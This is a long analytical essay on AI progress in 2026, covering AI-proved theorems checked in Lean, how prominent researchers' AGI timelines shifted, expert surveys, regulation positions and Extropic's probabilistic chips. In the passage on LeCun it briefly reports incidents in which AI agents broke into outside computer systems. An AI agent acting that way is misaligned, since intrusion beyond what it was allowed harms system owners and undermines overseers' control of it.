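In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Fewer than half came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate result. By mid-November, a sign error had led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. Aaronson noted that several AI results without Lean certificates have needed retraction, but none with them. More of the 722 papers may contain errors, since few people have had time to read hundreds of papers closely.

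These papers are relevant to Marcus's claim because many of them are informal proofs, in which no proof checker verifies the steps. After the release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". They are experts in Lean and worried about the rush to formalise everything, so they had no obvious reason to overstate the quality of the models' informal work.

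On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem dates from the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the best-known open question in computer science. It compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. They differ only in sign, but for a 30 by 30 table the standard method finds the determinant with about 9,000 multiplications, while the permanent written out in full has more than 10^32 terms. The proofs show that no sequence of additions and multiplications can make the permanent easy to calculate in the way the determinant is. Both companies supplied versions for the proof checker Lean.

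### Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people were drawing the wrong lessons from it. He stressed that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided Claude for months, and argued that AGI would have made his guidance unnecessary. Claude and Alpöge also relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in medicine or business. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, a remarkable use of brute force that led to little outside chess.

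He is right about the human guidance, and his point is supported by the fact that Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked in August. But needing a collaborator isn't evidence that Claude can't reason. Two mathematicians often prove a theorem together that neither could have proved alone, and by Alpöge's account some of the important ideas were Claude's. The VP ≠ VNP proofs also make it harder to attribute the results to one gifted person, since two companies produced them, though both employ mathematicians who may have helped.

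The comparison with Deep Blue fits Lean better than it fits Claude. Deep Blue's hardware and its rules for evaluating positions were useless for anything but chess. Lean is similarly specialised. It mainly checks proofs and fills in routine steps, and it cannot identify a chain of theta lifts as worth trying. That idea came from work with a language model that people also use to write software and answer letters. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison with Move 37, the AlphaGo move that surprised Go experts in 2016. AlphaGo is the closer parallel because it too combined learned judgement with exact rules.

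Marcus added that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques. Alpöge's description of chained theta lifts suggests otherwise, but number theorists will need to understand the argument before they can judge how new it is.

### Proof without understanding

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should do more than show that a theorem is true. Mathematicians value a proof because they can follow it, discuss its ideas and use them elsewhere. In principle, they can also check it themselves, without trusting anyone else. A reader of 17 million lines of code can do none of this and has to trust the computers that checked it.

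This is a good account of what mathematicians lose, but "empty" is too strong. Yates points out that hundreds of published results begin with "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and those results no longer depend on an assumption. The proof has also quickly become more readable. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, that passed the same kinds of checks. Rubinstein is using three AI systems to help write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. Its second draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

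De Toffoli and Duede's argument has less bearing on what AI can do. A correct but unreadable proof is enough if the test of intelligence is solving hard problems. As of 20 November, Claude had not passed the broader test, which includes explaining the solution so that others can learn from it, but the shortened proof and Rubinstein's guide are early evidence that it might.

### Tasks that a computer can check

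Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". The proof alarms him because he counts AI research among those things. He also responds to a suspicion about earlier results, that AI companies might be picking famous problems that happen to be easy for machines. He points out that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the result to watch for.

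His argument depends heavily on the word "definitely". Suppose a model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 5,000 attempts, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one is right, and a perfect checker will find it. Now suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. It will accept about five good answers and fifty bad ones, so an accepted answer has only a 9% chance of being good. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because it rewards accepted bad answers as much as good ones.

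Few fields have a checker as good as Lean, which checked a proposed solution to a 160-year-old problem within a day. Software tests catch only the mistakes the programmer thought to test for. Drug trials are fairly definitive, but each one takes years, and nobody can run 5,000 of them to find one good drug. AI research is somewhere in between. Researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss, but the large training runs needed to be sure are expensive. It is much harder to measure whether the method makes a model safer or wiser.

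In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The evidence of 2026 supports the claim that a chasm exists. In the same month that models proved VP ≠ VNP, METR rated them only borderline at designing AI evaluations. It is less clear that the chasm is growing, because the models had become better at designing evaluations over the year, and there is no common scale for comparing that improvement with their progress in proving theorems. Kapoor and colleagues also think that AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations adapt than by its capabilities, so a proof in number theory would change their expectations less than it would change Yudkowsky's.

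### Whether the proofs vindicate hybrid systems

Claude and Lean together are a hybrid system in the sense Marcus described in 2022, because a neural network proposes a proof and a program that follows exact rules checks it. His case for hybrids was right as advice to engineers. He listed formal verification among the reasons to build them, and without it nobody would have had good grounds to believe the proof.

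His more ambitious claim was that deep learning would stall without symbols. If "current architectures" means the network design, the proofs are strong evidence against the idea that a network can only interpolate between familiar examples. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's design, but it is probably a transformer or something close to one, and Claude found important steps in an argument that no person had found in 160 years. The proofs aren't evidence that such a network is reliable by itself, since Claude relied on Lean to catch its mistakes.

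If the phrase refers to the training recipe, the answer depends on how Claude was trained, which Anthropic has not made public. Claude may have learned to prove theorems through reinforcement learning in which Lean scored the attempts. If so, a symbolic program helped to create the network's skill, even when the network works without it. A supporter of scaling would call this ordinary reinforcement learning with a good source of rewards, which is also correct. In either case, the recipe has worked in a field where answers can be checked quickly and exactly.

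Current AI, taken as a whole system, can now do mathematics at the highest level when working with an expert. This did not require a new kind of AI. Lean was more than ten years old, and Claude used it by writing code, much as people do. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes checking his own research papers in Lean with the help of AI. He does this because he makes mistakes and wants to find them, and it doesn't imply that he can't reason without Lean.

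Researchers could help decide between the two sides by giving the same model a set of unsolved problems, allowing it to use Lean on only half of them, and having experts and checkers mark all the results. If the model found nearly as many correct ideas without Lean, Lean would mainly be a way of deciding which proofs to trust. If it found almost none without Lean, Marcus would have a much better case that the symbolic part does some of the reasoning. OpenAI's informal October papers suggest the first outcome, but outsiders don't know whether the models that wrote them used Lean.

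Even a clear win for hybrids in mathematics would not show how to build them for other kinds of work. As Marcus says, Mathlib is of little use in biology, business or robotics. A checker can help only after someone has stated the problem formally, which is difficult even in mathematics. Xena mentions a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in the subject. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated ones. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from those definitions, but people have to decide whether the definitions are right. Nobody has written a formal definition of a good outcome for a labour dispute or a patient's treatment.

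## How leading researchers' views have changed

News stories about famous AI researchers changing sides over scaling are common, but some are misleading because "changed their mind" can mean several things. A researcher may give a new estimate, such as ten years to AGI instead of thirty. Researchers may also redefine the goal, so their old and new estimates are for different machines. Or they may only change emphasis, for instance by talking about missing ideas after years of talking about bigger models, without withdrawing any earlier claims.

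| Researcher | Earlier statement | Later statement | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | 2014: a very big network with enough data is sure to succeed | 2025: current methods will improve but lack something important | Models generalise much worse than people |
| Yann LeCun | 2022: language models can't learn how the physical world works | November 2026: the same | Text holds too little information |
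| Richard Sutton | 2019: general methods that use more computing win | 2025: language models are a dead end | They don't learn from experience |
| Gary Marcus | 2022: deep learning alone is hitting a wall | November 2026: the Riemann proof is amazing but not AGI | It needed Lean and an expert |
| François Chollet | 2024: about ten years to AGI | 2025: about five | Reasoning models adapt to new problems |
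| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025: AI agents don't work yet | February 2026: coding agents basically work | His own programming |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Before 2023: 30 to 50 years or more | 2023 and 2025: 5 to 20 years | Language models did better than he expected |
| Yoshua Bengio | Before 2023: decades or centuries | 2023: a few years to a couple of decades | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Demis Hassabis | 2010: about 20 years | January 2026: an even chance by 2030 | Progress roughly on schedule |
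| Dario Amodei | 2023: like an educated person in conversation within two or three years | February 2026: probably one to three years from a "country of geniuses" | Steady returns from scaling |
| Sam Altman | November 2023: AGI needs another breakthrough | January 2025: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | Little stated |

The dates in the table aren't directly comparable because the researchers were predicting different things. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a date for a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. Amodei gave one for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and Hinton was predicting when digital intelligence would overtake ours.

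### Sutskever and the age of research

Sutskever was an early advocate of scaling. In 2012 he, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, an image classifier that beat its rivals so clearly that many researchers took up deep learning. In a 2014 talk he said that anyone who trained a very big network on a very big dataset was guaranteed to succeed. As late as March 2023, he disputed the common claim that a model trained to predict the next token could never surpass human ability.

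By the end of 2024, after leaving OpenAI and founding Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ilya Sutskever was talking about the limits of pretraining. He said at the NeurIPS conference that December that pretraining as researchers knew it would "unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He expected agents, machine-generated data and longer reasoning to take over. That end has not arrived yet, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unusually fast in 2026. But his prediction was about the supply of data running out, so the improvement would still be consistent with it if it came from using the same text better.

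He has given different dates for his well-known ages of research and scaling. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling. A year later he told Patel that the age of research ran from 2012 to 2020 and the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. The later version fits the history better because, as he pointed out in the same interview, AlexNet needed only two graphics chips and the original transformer no more than 64.

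Sutskever also gave his clearest estimate in that interview. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and an AI that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. Three days after the interview appeared, he added on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) describes this as walking back his comments. He did drop the idea of a stall, but he had already told Patel that current methods would continue to improve without being "it", and he still thought they would not be enough.

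Sutskever also redefined the goal. He thinks the term "AGI" caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs, and that pretraining then encouraged people to imagine a finished mind that can already do everything. By that standard, "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack most knowledge and learn what they need. He would rather build something like a brilliant 15-year-old who could be sent out to become a programmer or a doctor. His estimate of 5 to 20 years is therefore for a fast learner, which might at first do worse than today's models at many jobs.

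On safety, he said he had changed his mind over the past year. SSI had planned to build superintelligence without releasing products along the way. He now gave more weight to releasing AI gradually, because he thought people can't picture a powerful system until they see one. He also predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" as their systems began to feel powerful. Several industry leaders called for slower development in September 2026, which fits that prediction, although they may have had other reasons.

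In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing in SSI and that SSI's compute would grow tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever told Bloomberg, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The expansion follows from his earlier statement to Patel that a company can test a new idea with modest compute but needs much more to build the best possible system from it, so it need not signal a return to his old view.

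Nobody outside SSI can judge the idea. SSI had not released a notable model or paper when it announced the deal. In late August one of its investors said that a first model was days away, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The article also repeats claims from unnamed experts that SSI had found a way to update a model's weights while it processes text. Sutskever said nothing, and no release seems to have followed.

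### LeCun, Sutton and Marcus

LeCun has held the same opinion of language models through several generations. On 30 November 2026, IT之家 reported him repeating his argument about text. His examples have held up less well than the argument itself. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions about this correctly. LeCun can argue that they learned the sentence and not the physics, but he had predicted that they wouldn't learn even the sentence.

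Yann LeCun's estimate of when human-level AI will arrive has changed more than his theory. In March 2024 he told Lex Fridman it would take at least a decade and probably much longer. That October he wrote that it would take several years if not a decade, which he said was close to Sam Altman's "few thousand days". He added that it could easily take longer.

LeCun left Meta to build his alternative. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he told Mark Zuckerberg of his decision in November 2025, after 12 years at the company. He also disagrees about AI's dangers with Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, calls him the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried. He blames badly designed test environments for recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside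 computer systems. He is calm even though he thinks human-level AI could come within about ten years.

When Sutton called language models a dead end in 2025, he suggested that they might become another case of the principle in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", with systems full of human knowledge losing to ones that learn from their own experience. The essay doesn't discuss language models; he published it in March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2. But supporters of scaling had used it as a kind of manifesto, and many readers expected him to apply it in favor of language models. As a result, he is the researcher most often described as having reversed himself.

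Marcus has made more checkable predictions than most people in this debate. In early 2024 he forecast that by the end of the year there would be seven to ten models at about GPT-4's level, either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, a price war, and no reliable way to stop models from making up facts. He was largely right, but he left out reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024 and mattered more than anything on his list.

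His bets show how much depends on the choice of tasks. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk $100,000 that by the end of 2029 AI would manage no more than two of five things:

- follow a film
- answer questions about a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check

Musk never replied to Marcus's offer of a bet, which Marcus might have lost. AI already does much of the work of translating mathematical proofs into formal language, and the tests of understanding films and novels seem achievable in the three years left.

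Marcus is in a stronger position in a later bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, which runs to the end of 2027. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. Brundage had to be at least 91% confident for the bet to make sense. Three of the tasks are to produce a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, and if AI fails at all three, Brundage loses even if it does the other seven.

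### Chollet and Karpathy

Chollet shortened his estimate of the time to AGI because of a result on his own test. In June 2024 he told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, by ending the open publication of research and drawing everyone into language models. Six months later, he called o3's score on his puzzles a surprising and important jump in ability. In August 2025 he said his estimate had fallen from about ten years to about five, because the newest systems could adapt to problems they hadn't seen.

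Chollet's change of view was consistent with his theory. He had always said that a model that only retrieves what it learned in pretraining would fail at new problems, and he regards a model that works through a problem step by step as a different kind of system. Supporters of scaling consider both part of the same research programme, so they can agree with him about what happened in December 2024 but disagree about whether it proved him right.

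Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's AI work, has often written about what machines can't do. In a 2012 blog post, he discussed a photograph of Barack Obama secretly pressing his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. Karpathy listed everything a computer would have to understand to see why the photograph was funny. He concluded that the field was "really, really far away", but later language models could explain the joke.

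In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away. He said agents lacked continual learning and couldn't use a computer well, among other faults, and he expected fixing these problems to take about ten years. He later added that his timelines were five to ten times longer than those he heard at San Francisco parties, but optimistic compared with those of people who dismissed AI. Between November and December he went from writing about 80% of his code himself to leaving about 80% to agents, and in February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

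He didn't withdraw his ten-year estimate for AGI. But in October he had cited the weakness of agents as a reason to expect a long wait, and about two months later that reason no longer held for programming.

### Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis

Hinton changed his estimate more sharply than anyone else in the table. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He gave two main reasons. Language models could do things he had not expected so soon, such as explain why a joke is funny, and he had come to believe that digital minds have an advantage over brains because thousands of copies can learn different things and then share their weights.

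In August 2025 Hinton again said 5 to 20 years. Taken literally, this moved the window two years later even though models had improved a great deal, so the range is better read as "fairly soon, and I can't be precise". His record is also a reason for caution. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years, but radiologists are still in demand.

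Bengio shortened his estimate in the same months of 2023. He told the US Senate that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might take a few years or a couple of decades. Elsewhere he gave a 95% chance that superhuman AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. Two years later, Sutskever also estimated 5 to 20 years. Hinton's, Bengio's and Sutskever's views should not count as independent evidence, because Sutskever was Hinton's student and all three have watched the same models. But their agreement about dates is interesting because they disagree about methods. Sutskever thinks an important principle is still missing, whereas Hinton changed his mind because of what existing methods had already achieved.

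Hassabis's views have changed little. He and his co-founders described DeepMind in 2010 as roughly a 20-year project, and in January 2026 he gave an even chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He has also kept to a middle position on how to get there. In December 2025 he said that companies must push scaling as far as it will go, since it will be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. But he also said that AGI would probably require one or two more breakthroughs comparable to the transformer.

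Hassabis's position is sensible but hard to prove wrong. If AGI arrives through better reinforcement learning and memory, he can call those the breakthroughs, even if others consider them incremental improvements. He has made his position easier to test by naming continual learning and world models among the missing pieces, since people will be able to see whether a system without them reaches AGI.

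### Amodei and Altman

Amodei has believed in scaling since before the scaling laws were published. His timelines are the shortest in the table, and some of his forecasts have held up. In August 2023 he told Patel that within two or three years a model might seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, which is a fair description of the models of 2025. In October 2024 he wrote that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In February 2026 he gave it about a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, and his hunch was one to three years.

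He has also predicted progress too early. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September, according to him, this was true of some teams at Anthropic, but it was not true of programming in general. Forecasts based on what happens inside an AI company may therefore be too early for the rest of the economy.

Altman's statements have varied more. In April 2023 he said that the era of ever larger models was ending and that OpenAI would improve them in other ways. That November he told an audience in Cambridge that copying human text would not lead to superintelligence and that AGI needed another breakthrough. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. He didn't say what the breakthrough was, but between those two statements OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, which learned by reinforcement as well as by copying text.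 If those models explain the change, he had a good reason for it. By August 2025, though, he was saying that "AGI" was no longer a very useful term, which makes it harder to hold him to his January claim.

In 2026 Altman's emphasis shifted towards safety. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI must set its pace according to safety, not business pressure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that he and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become and to put safeguards in place before each increase. Sutskever had told Patel a year earlier that it would help if somebody could cap the power of the strongest AI, though he didn't know how. Altman's proposal isn't a retreat from scaling, since agreeing on a limit would have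 little point if he expected current methods to stop short of it.

### Money on both sides

Most of these people have money at stake. Investors value SSI at $32 billion, and it has raised more than $7 billion. Nvidia has not disclosed how much it invested, but Bloomberg put the figure at $5 billion, according to Verdict. LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion. Chollet and Sutton have each co-founded a company that pursues his own approach, and Marcus has founded two AI companies. Constantin (2026) points out in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was predicting a "big bubble explosion" at the leading laboratories while selling the alternative.

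The heads of those laboratories have far more at stake in scaling. A single OpenAI funding round in March 2025 was worth up to $40 billion, more than five times what SSI has raised in total. If investors came to believe that larger training runs would not pay off, OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to finance their computing. Nvidia gains whoever is right. It looked at SSI's unpublished research before investing and says that SSI has reached significant milestones. But it also sells chips to SSI, and Globes expects it to earn back its investment through those sales.

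Incentives like these make exaggeration more likely. Claims that only an interested party can check, such as SSI's milestones or OpenAI's account of what its next models will do, therefore deserve less trust. But as with e/acc's backers, a motive doesn't make a claim false, and belief often comes before the money. LeCun criticised language models for years while Meta employed him and spent heavily on building them. Amodei believed in scaling before he co-founded Anthropic. People with a strong view about what will work tend to start companies to pursue it, and investors who share that view fund them.

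Sutskever's timing is less reassuring, because he began to stress the limits of pretraining in public only after founding a company that couldn't outspend its rivals. He told Patel that the gap in research budgets between SSI and its rivals was smaller than the gap in headline figures, because SSI doesn't serve customers. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spends $5 to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, about twice what SSI had raised by then. However, when SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation, Sutskever turned down Meta's offer to buy it, which he probably would have accepted if he had only wanted money.

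It isn't always clear which views a person's incentives favor. Some critics think Amodei and Altman warn about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. LeCun told Forlini that the warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". These guesses about the commercial effect conflict, and neither is evidence of whether the warnings are true.

The best remedy is a check that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Anthropic stood to gain enormously from having proved the Riemann hypothesis, but that stopped mattering once Lean's volunteers had compiled the proof. Few claims about AGI can be checked this way, which is why so much of the argument is about motives.

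### Whether the famous speak for the field

Eleven well-known people are a poor sample of AI researchers. Journalists quote them partly because their views are bold, and several run companies. Surveys give a better idea of what other researchers think, although each has its own problems.

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is the most direct evidence of researchers' views on whether scaling is enough, and Sutskever and LeCun are much closer to the majority than Amodei is.

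The survey is weak evidence in other ways. Respondents volunteered and chose which topics to answer, so the 76% is a share of fewer than 475 people. About two-thirds worked in universities and only about a fifth in companies, where most of the largest models are built. They answered when reasoning models were only months old. The question also left "current approaches" undefined, so a researcher who considered reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning new could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected AGI by 2030.

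In the largest survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those invited took part in the survey, which ran in autumn 2023. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. According to Sarma and colleagues, the date for an even chance of this was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before, and the date for an even chance of full automation of labour was 2116, 48 years earlier.

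The 69 years between the two medians are hard to take seriously, since a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires economic deployment. But Grace's team told respondents to both questions to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. A likelier explanation is that people answer differently when they picture tasks and when they picture whole occupations. Wording matters even within one definition, where it can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. (Language models drafted most of the RAND report's text, under human direction and fact-checking, so its glosses need checking against the original.)

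The survey appeared in a journal only in October 2025, but its answers predate every reasoning model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer forecasts, from April and May 2026, of when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate predictions.

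Both dates assume that the milestone arrives this century. If a forecaster gave a 20% chance that it wouldn't, the date by which it had a 50% chance overall would be later. The milestone is strict, because a single occupation that was hard to automate would delay it. It leaves out physical work, which Grace's question included, yet the experts' median date is three years later. The two panels contained different people, and the comparison suggests that the choice of respondents can affect the forecast as much as events between the surveys.

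The famous researchers differ from the experts in these surveys mainly in their dates. Nearly all of them, including the critics of language models, expect human-level AI sooner than the median expert does. LeCun's "several years if not a decade" implies a date around 2034, and the middle of Sutskever's range is about 2038. Both dates are well before 2050, so these forecasts are poor evidence that AGI is far away. Prediction markets and models based on growth in compute also give dates in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues, and some heads of laboratories expect AGI within one to four years.

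Sarma and colleagues give the shift towards earlier dates more weight because it appears across independent methods. But the methods are not fully independent, since forecasters read about the same models and about one another's forecasts. Repeated revisions in the same direction also suggest that forecasters have been reacting too slowly. If they had fully accounted for the evidence each time, the next revision would have been about as likely to lengthen their timelines as to shorten them.

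### What forecasters said about the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann proof is one of the few famous milestones for which forecasters had predicted a date before it arrived. Mowshowitz reports that just before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, was about 2035. As recently as July, it had been in the 2040s. He adds that many forecasters there don't update their numbers continuously, so a fresh estimate would have been somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026.

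Claude did no better at predicting its own success. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it said 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Even the Metaculus date of mid-2035 implied a chance of about 0.9% for any 40 days, assuming a 50% chance of a proof by then and the same chance every day. Claude later concluded that its biggest mistake was failing to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

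Afterwards, a betting market's price for a solution to P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low and the new price was an overreaction. Market prices also implied a 16% chance of a verified solution before the end of 2026, then 37 days away.

Forecasters were clearly too cautious about AI's progress in mathematics, which makes it more likely that they are too cautious about other checkable work, including parts of AI research. This error is much weaker evidence about the median forecast of 2050, because the milestone in that forecast also requires AI to outdo the best managers, therapists and negotiators.

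## Whether the case for acceleration depends on scaling

A reliable forecast of AGI would not settle how fast anyone should build it. Well-known people hold all four combinations of views on whether current methods are enough and whether development should go faster:

| | Go faster, or at least don't slow down | Slow down or regulate more |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods may be enough | Sam Altman in 2025 | Yoshua Bengio, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
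| Current methods will fall short | Yann LeCun, Guillaume Verdon | Gary Marcus |

LeCun and Marcus both think language models won't reach human-level intelligence, but they disagree about regulation. LeCun told the Financial Times in October 2023 that "regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive". He accepts rules for particular products but thinks rules on research would protect a few large companies. Marcus told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that companies had built machines "like bulls in a china shop". He wanted a government agency to review AI systems before they were widely released, as drug regulators do with medicines. Marcus worries about these systems because they are unreliable, so his doubts about the technology are part of his case for regulating it.

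Yudkowsky and Bengio want restraint because the methods might work. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that the world should "shut it all down". In their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares warn that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone. Bengio said he signed the 2023 letter to "slow down the development of giant AI systems". He fits the table less closely because his argument requires only that scaling has a serious chance of success.

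Altman has held three of the four positions. In 2023 he told the Senate hearing where Marcus also testified that government intervention would be "critical", and that November he said AGI needed another breakthrough. By January 2025 he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and that May he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In 2026 he changed his position on regulation again, calling for agreed limits on how intelligent AI systems become, but he did not withdraw his claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

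Amodei doesn't fit any box, because he expects scaling to work and wants companies to slow down, but opposes a pause.

Even Verdon, the founder of e/acc, expects progress on today's hardware to level off, and he has started a company on that basis.

### Extropic's chips

Verdon said on Hsu's podcast that AI will be in a "local optimum" for a while because "there's only so many nuclear reactors we can build to power GPUs", the chips that run most AI. A local optimum is a solution that no small change can improve, though a very different one might be better. He expects "physics-based AI" to start the next cycle of progress. He admitted that he was biased, since his company, Extropic, is trying to build it.

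Extropic's *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) explains that most of the energy in an ordinary chip is used to move information, because each signal has to charge a wire. Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* describes how engineers also use far more energy to switch a bit than random thermal motion could supply, so that this noise doesn't corrupt the calculation. A language model does an enormous amount of exact arithmetic on such chips to work out the probability of each possible next token, then usually picks one at random. Extropic wants to use the noise to make the random choice directly.

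The basic part is a pbit, a small transistor circuit whose output flickers between two states. An input voltage controls how much time it spends in each. On a chip, that voltage depends on the pbit's neighbours:

probability of being "on" = σ(2 × (sum of weight × neighbour's state + bias))

Each neighbour counts as +1 if it is on and −1 if it is off, and σ is the S-shaped function used for METR's time horizons. Suppose a pbit has no bias and four neighbours, each with a weight of 0.2. If three are on and one is off, the sum is 0.4 and the pbit is on 69% of the time. The chip updates half the pbits, then the other half. After many repetitions, the pattern of on and off pbits is a random sample from a probability distribution set by the weights. Training adjusts the weights until likely patterns look like the training data, such as pictures of shirts.

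Earlier designs became very slow as the data got more complicated. Each pattern has an "energy", a number that is low for likely patterns, so shirts and shoes are like two valleys with a ridge of meaningless patterns between them. A chip that starts in the shirt valley may never produce a shoe, because the chance of climbing the ridge falls exponentially with its height. The chance is about 1 in 22,000 for a height of 10 and 1 in 485 million for a height of 20.

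Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), including Verdon, proposed a solution in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*. They add noise to training pictures in stages and train a separate small model to undo each stage. Each model only has to make a picture a little cleaner, so its valleys are shallow. To make a new picture, the chip starts with random dots and runs the models in order.

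### What the 10,000-fold figure measures

Jelinčič and colleagues estimate that such a chip would use about 10,000 times less energy per picture than a GPU. Their main formula is

energy = stages × rounds of updating × number of pbits × energy per update

Generating a picture takes about 20 nanojoules, given eight stages of 250 rounds each, a 70 by 70 grid of pbits and 2 femtojoules per update.

The researchers tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of tiny clothing images, with every pixel reduced to black or white. They built and measured only the circuit that produces random bits. They simulated the rest on GPUs and calculated its energy use from a physical model. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*, which reports the paper's publication in a journal, also stresses this limitation. The comparison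 favors the GPU in one way, because it uses the manufacturer's efficiency figure, which real workloads rarely match. But a GPU is a general-purpose chip, and a digital chip designed only for tiny black-and-white images would be harder to beat.

The advantage was much smaller on harder data. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the team added an ordinary neural network to translate between photographs and pbits. This hybrid used roughly ten times less energy than a purely conventional model. If the chip does 90% of the work with almost no energy, the remaining 10% still uses as much energy as before, so the total can't fall by more than a factor of ten. Jelinčič and colleagues write that it would be "naive" to expect their grid of pbits to model any data, however complex, just by being made larger. Adding more pbits sometimes made the results worse unless the team also added connections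 or let the chip run longer.

Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announced the finished design of the company's first large chip, Z1, with 269,568 pbits and a power draw of less than one watt. Early customers are due to get it in 2027, when Extropic also plans a cluster of a billion pbits. The cluster would need about 3,700 chips, which would draw less than four kilowatts in total, excluding the surrounding equipment. Other groups are building similar machines, including one at UC Santa Barbara, whose *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes a machine that links 18 chips.

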